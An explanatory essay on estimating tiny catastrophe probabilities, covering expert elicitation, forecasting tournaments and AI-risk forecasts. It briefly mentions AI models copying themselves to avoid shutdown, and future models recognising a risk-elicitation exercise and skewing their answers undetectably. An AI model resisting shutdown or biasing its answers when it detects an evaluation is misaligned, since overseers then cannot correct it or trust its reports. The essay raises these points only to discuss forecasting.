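- a worker becomes infected in a given year: 1 in 50
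- nobody notices before the worker is contagious: 1 in 5
- the worker infects people outside the laboratory: 2 in 5
- health authorities fail to contain the outbreak: 1 in 8
- the resulting pandemic kills more than 10% of the world's population: 1 in 100

Multiplied together, these give two in a million a year.

An error of a factor of two would be respectable for any single estimate, but if all five estimates are too low by that much, the true overall probability is 32 times higher, at 64 in a million. If all five are twice too high, it is about one in 16 million. Errors in random directions partly cancel, and five independent errors of a factor of two typically leave the overall estimate wrong by a factor of about five. But the same people usually estimate all the steps, and a panel that underestimates one is likely to underestimate the others. Wright and colleagues warn that multiplying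 the parts magnifies any such shared bias. In one of their experiments, probabilities built up from parts were no better calibrated than probabilities that people had judged directly.

An omitted path does a different kind of damage. Suppose the two in a million is exactly right for accidents, but nobody considered that someone might release the virus on purpose, and that the chance of a catastrophe this way is ten in a million. If the two paths are independent, the chance of at least one is

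1 − (1 − 0.000002) × (1 − 0.00001),

or almost exactly 12 in a million, six times the original estimate. Errors in the individual steps can go either way, but leaving out a path can only make the total too low, because no path has a negative probability. Improving the estimates for the accident chain does nothing to fix this.

Adding more steps also involves a trade-off, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found when they used decomposition to model AI risks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody has written down, which an expert judging a whole stage at once can allow for. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for each small step, in which case the product of their estimates describes no scenario that any of them had in mind. The usual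 remedy for missing routes is a "leak" term, an extra probability for causes outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 specialists and concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that many current estimates of AI risk may in effect be lower bounds. Such estimates can still help to compare safeguards, but they can't show that a risk is below a legal limit, because that requires an upper bound.

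### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 in 10,000. A regulator who tolerates risks up to 1 in 1,000 would step in if they used the arithmetic mean but not if they used the geometric mean.

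The arithmetic mean is appropriate when one of the experts is basically right but nobody knows which. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 200. Changing the lower estimate to 1 in a billion would barely affect this result.

With the geometric mean, the same change would cut the result from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 316,000. If even one expert answers zero, the combined estimate is zero. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are trying to measure the same thing and tend to miss by some multiple, so that an estimate ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low.

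Cooke's data offer some indirect evidence. In 33 studies, he compared weighted and unweighted arithmetic averages with a harmonic average, which is pulled even closer to the lowest value than a geometric one. Averaging whole distributions this way gives little probability to any outcome that one expert considers implausible, so the combined ranges are narrow. They proved too narrow, and in 18 of the 33 studies the seed answers fitted the harmonic average so badly that a standard statistical test would have rejected it. The studies covered ordinary quantities rather than tiny probabilities, but the result is a reason to be wary of rules that let one confident expert overrule the rest.

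When two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, the experts probably have different theories of how the catastrophe would happen. Hanea and colleagues note that some specialists would then give the decision-maker both estimates, with the reasoning behind each, rather than average them. That seems better here than either mean.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The MIT and Queensland survey of 272 experts was a three-round Delphi study held between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. After each round they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own previous answers, which the organisers had pre-filled. About four in five completed all three rounds.

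On average, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further measures, and a 12% chance with cost-effective precautions. Their estimates for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were almost the same. Even with precautions, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These numbers depend heavily on what counted as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Two experts could therefore both give 20% while one was thinking of an expensive cyberattack and the other of a permanent dictatorship. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

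If 18 of the risks each had an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The researchers warn against combining the estimates this way, because the risks overlap and one event could count under several headings. They also concede that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Three rounds of feedback can clear up misunderstandings within a panel, but they can't correct any such selection bias.

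### Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, the research group behind the method of Murray and colleagues, has used IDEA for the narrower problem of estimating how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. For each type of attack, the group multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. It breaks the probability of success down into a chain of steps. Analysts first estimate all of these values for attacks without AI, mostly from past incidents. Experts then judge how each value would change if the attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular test problem but nothing harder.

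*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that covered a single link in such a chain, the chance that criminals who have already tricked their way into a large company manage to create and install malware. The organisers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models then available, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems they were shown. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question. They had 15 minutes for each problem, including the discussion. The organisers discarded two experts' answers after learning that those experts had misread the question. The two discussion groups' estimates differed by almost 17 percentage points on average, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

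*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports expert estimates for a full model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They needed up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with ranges and reasons. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1.

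The group also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the panel's average gave wider ranges, as one might hope. The extent to which they did varied, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8 and a mean of 0.38. One expert, apparently overlooking the value the organisers had supplied for attacks without AI, gave an estimate for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of that value.

In the models, AI increased the expected damage for seven of nine types of attack, though some of the estimates relied on simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. In their account of the method, they also acknowledge a problem for catastrophes. The ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so the estimated total will probably be too low if a few extreme attacks cause most of the harm.

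### Language models as panel members

The ransomware model took each expert weeks or months, so SaferAI also simulated five experts by giving a language model five different professional profiles. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly. In their version of Delphi, five copies of a model receive different profiles, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and another copy summarises the answers between rounds. Nobody can check the probabilities a risk model needs, so they first tested the panels on published results showing how often various AI systems solved sets of hacking problems. They hid one result and asked a panel to predict it. The panels, made up of copies of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage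 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panels' ranges contained the true result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

They then used the models to repeat three studies of human experts. The models' answers were close to the experts' for values near known baselines but differed more for values farther from them. In a study of melting ice sheets, for instance, the experts' median estimate of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming was 120 millimetres, and the models' was about 65. Both models are from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

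The most useful result came from an error on a ransomware question about how much victims pay. Both panels gave figures below the value for attacks without AI, and their written reasoning showed that four of the five panellists had averaged in the victims who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to answer the new version would have taken weeks.

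However, agreement within such a panel means little. Different profiles on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart at first and 0.5 points apart after the feedback. The same profile on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 points apart afterward. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and analysts should compare different models to gauge how uncertain an estimate is.

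None of these tests involved probabilities near one in a million. Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern specific to AI risk, that the systems making the estimates belong to the same family as the systems being assessed. If future models can recognise such an exercise, their answers may be biased in ways that are hard to detect without outside evidence to compare them with.

### Confidence and validity

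Rae and Alexander, who study engineering safety, ask whether structured procedures make estimates better or just more believable. Decision-makers trust an expert more than a layperson, a panel more than one expert, and a panel that followed a named procedure most of all. Rae and Alexander doubt that accuracy increases correspondingly. They accept that suitable elicitation methods, including combining several people's judgements, can improve estimates. But they find it plausible that experts deserve special standing only where the causes are local and well understood, and they see no evidence that elaborate processing of the answers beats simple ways of combining them.

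The best evidence against the more sceptical reading comes from Cooke's method, because it is the one that scores experts' performance. Hanea and colleagues report that across 63 studies with 322 experts, weighting experts by performance usually gave better calibrated and more informative results than weighting them equally. Such comparisons are weaker when they use the same seed questions both to set the weights and to grade the result. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and grading on the others. Abigail Colson and Cooke published the largest such analysis in 2017. Performance weights still did better in most studies, though less reliably than before, so at least one fairly elaborate procedure does more than make estimates look rigorous.

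But cross-validation shows only that skill on some seed questions carries over to others. It doesn't test whether that skill carries over to rare events, for which people most want a procedure. Several of the steps that make an elicitation look professional have little evidence behind them, even for ordinary quantities. Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that training experts improves the results of these procedures, and none measuring the facilitator's effect.

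Rae and Alexander, then, are largely right to be pessimistic about the final probability of a rare catastrophe, but too pessimistic about some of the estimates behind it, such as how often a type of valve sticks. A careful procedure does not make the whole chain of estimates, or the model that connects them, as trustworthy as the best single estimate.

Organisers can at least test whether their experts would notice a bad number. SaferAI asked a cybersecurity specialist to review 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified and supported with invented justifications. The specialist objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents, but the check takes little effort. If a panel on rarer disasters missed the false numbers, there would be reason to doubt its other estimates.

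## Rewarding accuracy when the outcome cannot be checked

Cooke's method rewards well-calibrated experts with more influence over the result, while forecasting tournaments give the best forecasters money or recognition. Organisers ask questions with deadlines and score each forecast once they know the answer. This works for elections and oil prices. It works less well for rare catastrophes, because the wait for an answer is long and the usual scores hardly change when a small probability becomes ten times larger.

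### Scoring small probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the same example it is ln 0.7, or about −0.36, and higher is better. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

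The Brier and log scores treat unexpected disasters very differently. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of one in a thousand and another gave it one in a million. Their Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.998 and 0.999998. Their log scores are −6.9 and −13.8, and anyone who said the disaster was impossible gets minus infinity. The log score is therefore better suited to rare events, but it still does little to separate such forecasters until a disaster happens.

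Take a risk whose true probability is 0.1%, and compare a forecast of 0.1% with a forecast of 1%. On the Brier score, the better forecast wins by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 a question on average. If a sponsor paid $100 a point, exaggerating the risk tenfold would cost the forecaster less than a cent. On the log score the average advantage is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067,

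or 67 cents at the same rate.

The sum of these log-score differences over independent questions is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour one forecaster over the other. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, about 2.996, which takes roughly 445 questions at an average gain of 0.00674 each. The odds after 445 questions still depend heavily on luck. There is a 64% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the odds reach 56 to 1, but a single event would reduce them to less than 6 to 1. Distinguishing a forecast of one in a million from a forecast of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 450,000 questions.

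### Bets on the end of the world

Answers to the most important questions also arrive too late to motivate anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, observes that scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results, nor gamblers for their winnings. Tournament organisers also need feedback to find out which forecasters are good.

Extinction adds a further difficulty because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. Even people who fear it have no reason to buy such a bet at any price, so a betting market would show a probability near zero whatever traders believed.

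A bet on human extinction can work if the winnings are paid in advance. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 today, and the worried person promises to pay back a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still around. The worried person can use the money now, and the sceptic profits if humanity survives.

But this is also a loan, so it can easily be hard to infer the belief from the interest rate. At 5% interest, someone who lends $100 would want $163 back after ten years. A borrower who sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time should be willing to promise up to 163/0.9, or $181, since they expect a one in ten chance of never having to pay. That amounts to an interest rate of 6.1%, which a poor credit record could also explain. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, the difference is 16 cents. The sceptic also has to trust that someone who thinks the world may end will keep enough money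 to repay the loan.

Another partial remedy is to ask about outcomes that will be known within a few years. The economist and columnist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe smaller losses of money or life, which may help them judge larger risks. In one recent survey, experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Probabilities in this range are far easier to score. But it is hard to know what they imply about larger risks, since someone can expect a deadly failure at a power grid and still doubt that AI will ever kill hundreds of millions of people.

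### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without using the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, splitting them into separate groups, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you think the others are honest and careful, your best guess at their answer is your own best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other.

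Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could converge on an answer other than their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group will do the serious work whatever the others do, and everyone expects that work to lead to the same figure, then 500 million is the only stable answer. The method therefore depends on recruiting people who care about being right.

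The paper also has a more general model, in which a forecaster who submits *f* receives

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*.

Here θ is the true value, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, *C* is the cost of the effort, α is the weight the forecaster puts on the truth, and π is the size of the prize. Each forecaster sees one piece of evidence, which may be too high or too low but is right on average. The forecaster's best strategy is then to report what the evidence suggests, and a larger prize makes it worth gathering better evidence.

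The weakness is that the prize depends only on the formula's second term, which doesn't contain the truth. If everyone's evidence is too low by the same amount, *f* and *f̄* fall together and nobody loses any money. The argument for honest reporting still holds, but a larger prize makes the estimates more precise without correcting the shared error. Karger and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that the evidence is unbiased, which is much easier to accept for next month's oil price than for human extinction.

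They discuss several other ways the method could fail. Forecasters might coordinate with friends on the other team, or do as little work as they think the others will. They might also ignore something they know if they doubt that the others know it. Large teams are supposed to help with this last problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That doesn't apply to a trade secret or a specialist's hard-won intuition, which outsiders may have no chance of finding.

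#### The experimental evidence

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. The participants answered ten questions that would resolve within the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the five people with the best Brier scores, another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that the winners would be drawn by lot.

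On the main measure, which compared people's middle estimates with the outcomes, the Brier and reciprocal groups did equally well, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. This difference deserves less weight because the measure adds up the squared distance from the outcome to every point in the range, so it also penalises wide ranges that honestly reflect uncertainty.

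The result shows that a prize for matching skilled forecasters can make people try about as hard as a prize for being right. It provides little evidence about what happens when the skilled forecasters share an error, because the superforecasters were the most accurate group in the study on the main measure, so matching them was nearly the same task as getting the right answer.

In a second study, two teams of twelve proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19 with no new policy and under 13 hypothetical policies or packages of policies. The researchers report that the forecasters converged on recommendations that still looked sensible in hindsight. Nobody can observe what would have happened under most of the policies, which makes this study closer to the method's intended use but a weaker test of it.

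### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of reciprocal scoring so far was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

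Hadshar and the institute give the final medians for AI in a joint post. The threshold for catastrophe was, as usual, the death of 10% of humanity, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
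| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was 200 times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions whose answers would not soon embarrass them. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones.

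Even the outcome would provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks who will have been right if AI hasn't killed everyone by 2100, the people who said 3% or the superforecasters, who said 0.4%. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. Someone who had considered the two groups equally credible would then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. The post adds that with probabilities this low, fine-tuning an answer for a little extra money probably isn't worth the effort.

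For questions that ran past 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the median forecasts of the experts and of the superforecasters. Their reciprocal score depended on those predictions. People could therefore state an unpopular view without giving up the prize, but the score did not reward them for making their own forecast accurate.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth by reciprocal score had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate, because that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also suggests that the superforecasters may have scored well because they knew how other superforecasters think. They are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts with one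 another, and they were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. If so, the score partly measured how familiar forecasters were with one another, and the group could share an error without lowering anyone's score.

Despite these disagreements, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

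### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's participants may have had too many questions to argue properly about any one of them, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to discuss only AI. It reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The other eleven were worried specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

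At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover) by 2100. The median worried participant gave 25%. After eight weeks the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates said that the project's arguments weren't the reason. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

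The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to such a question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

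This is less surprising than it sounds, because even a result that made a sceptic ten times as worried would only raise a forecast of 0.12% to 1.2%, still far from 20%. The two sides also cared about different evidence. The worried group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI was going, while the sceptics were looking for lethal technologies or an AI system actually seeking power.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The median probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

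The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to other large animals since humans arrived. One reader of the institute's summary argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, this is strong evidence against it. That would be more persuasive if those records covered similar questions. The institute also chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm views may be especially unlikely to change their minds.

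Another crux that both groups found highly informative was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way may be a sensible use of other people's knowledge, but it could also let a shared error persist, because each member of a group may be waiting for the others to change their minds first.

### Who did better on questions with answers

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts on those questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. On three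 other tests of AI, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual results between two and three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had.

The log score shows how much more informative these questions are than questions about extinction. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The real odds are much lower because the results are far from independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong.

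The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

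The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views about long-term risks, and found that every correlation was close to zero. So far, this comparison gives no reason to trust one camp over the other about 2100.

More recent evidence on the pace of AI again favours the experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Astral Codex Ten gives another example from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. The same post notes that some experts regard these misses as one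 correlated error, which needn't continue.

The tournament's closing survey gives a rough idea of how far this should move someone who had trusted the superforecasters on extinction. When participants were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who accepted that AI was coming quickly would have been about four times as worried as before, but still much less worried than the experts. Most of the remaining difference is about what very capable AI would do, and maths competitions provide little evidence on that.

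*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in October 2026, objects that these probabilities don't come from any validated model or method, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that policymakers see. The 38 questions offer limited support for this objection. They tested forecasters on the next three years, and the institute could not tell from good results on them who was right about the longer-term risks.

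### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public, to follow how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP.

Predictions of other people's answers can be misread, as an early mistake by the Forecasting Research Institute shows. The institute wanted a forecast of whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, but these categories were too vague to check against the world. It therefore asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every forecaster expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid",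 even though none of them expected it to be the panel's most common answer. The institute corrected the wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe with the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians with no scenario specified.

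| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% figure for risk by 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The newer panel includes different people and covers a wider range of professions, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

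Under rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Under slow progress, that share was about 30%.

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That figure compares the forecasts, and the speed of AI progress may itself add a different amount of risk. Karger and colleagues used mask mandates to explain this problem in their work on reciprocal scoring. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when an epidemic is severe, so forecasters may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have weak regulation or intense competition between countries, either of which could be dangerous. The panel's written reasons support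 some direct effect of speed, since both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

The tenth survey, which ran until 7 July 2026, covered possible benefits of AI such as longer lives and economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* contains no new estimates of catastrophe, so the May and June figures appear to be the panel's most recent.

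In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. It asks four leading models the same kind of question and takes the median, which on 10 September was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice the human experts'. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Two months earlier, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. That is a reason to take the models seriously on short-term questions, but they have no more of a track record than people do on forecasts for 2050 and 2100.

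## How to correct a tiny estimate for the chance that it is wrong

When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a serious mistake in the argument behind that estimate is usually much greater. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how a reader should allow for this. It appeared in the year that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, first started up amid fears that it might destroy the Earth.

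### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the report's argument is sound. The report's figure is P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not it is sound, which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In Ord and colleagues' example, the report's figure is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if there were a flaw, and gives that a chance of one in a thousand too. Then

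P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been wrong.

Lowering the report's own figure to one in a trillion, or even zero, would barely change the reader's estimate, which would still be about one in a million. Bethe's statement that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" therefore couldn't justify a probability of zero for anyone who thought he might have made a mistake. Writers can allow for errors in parts of their argument, for instance by reaching the same conclusion in two ways, but they can't fully allow for an error in the whole, because that would take another argument, which might also be wrong.

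### Theory, model and calculation

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, checked a calculation of the chance that the test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In his account, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, he told the physicist who had asked for the check that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he didn't know about the formulas for how oxygen and nitrogen would react, since nobody could have done experiments at those energies. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

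Ord and colleagues separate these kinds of error. A theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's mechanics. A model applies a theory to a particular case, which means deciding what to include and what to ignore. The calculation then gets a number out of the model. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

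assuming that calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but an engineer can still use it to build a bridge.

As a made-up example, suppose the theory has a one in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, the model has a one in 100 chance of being inadequate, and the calculation has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a 1.2% chance of failing. A computer that caught every calculation error would only reduce this to about 1.1%.

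Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and how fast rock conducts heat. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, so no amount of checking would have revealed the mistake. Ord and colleagues give no rate for such failures, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them. In an earlier blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord argued that collider physics was especially exposed to them. Physicists already knew that their theories of gravity and quantum mechanics did not fit together, and they had built the collider partly to study physics they did not understand.

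Ord and colleagues' example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Here too Ord and colleagues have no error rate. They observe only that experts made the mistake in a hard science while knowing that the stakes were high.

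Calculation errors are easier to count. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so they looked at hospitals, where a mistake in a simple calculation can kill someone. About 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are thousands of times better. They suggest a rate of about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Mistakes are more likely in longer arguments. With 30 steps and a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%.

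They also cite a study which found that about 11% of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* showed that another of the study's analyses used the wrong test. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008) then criticised this correction in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, and admitted that they and everyone else involved had missed a further point.

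### What counts as a flaw

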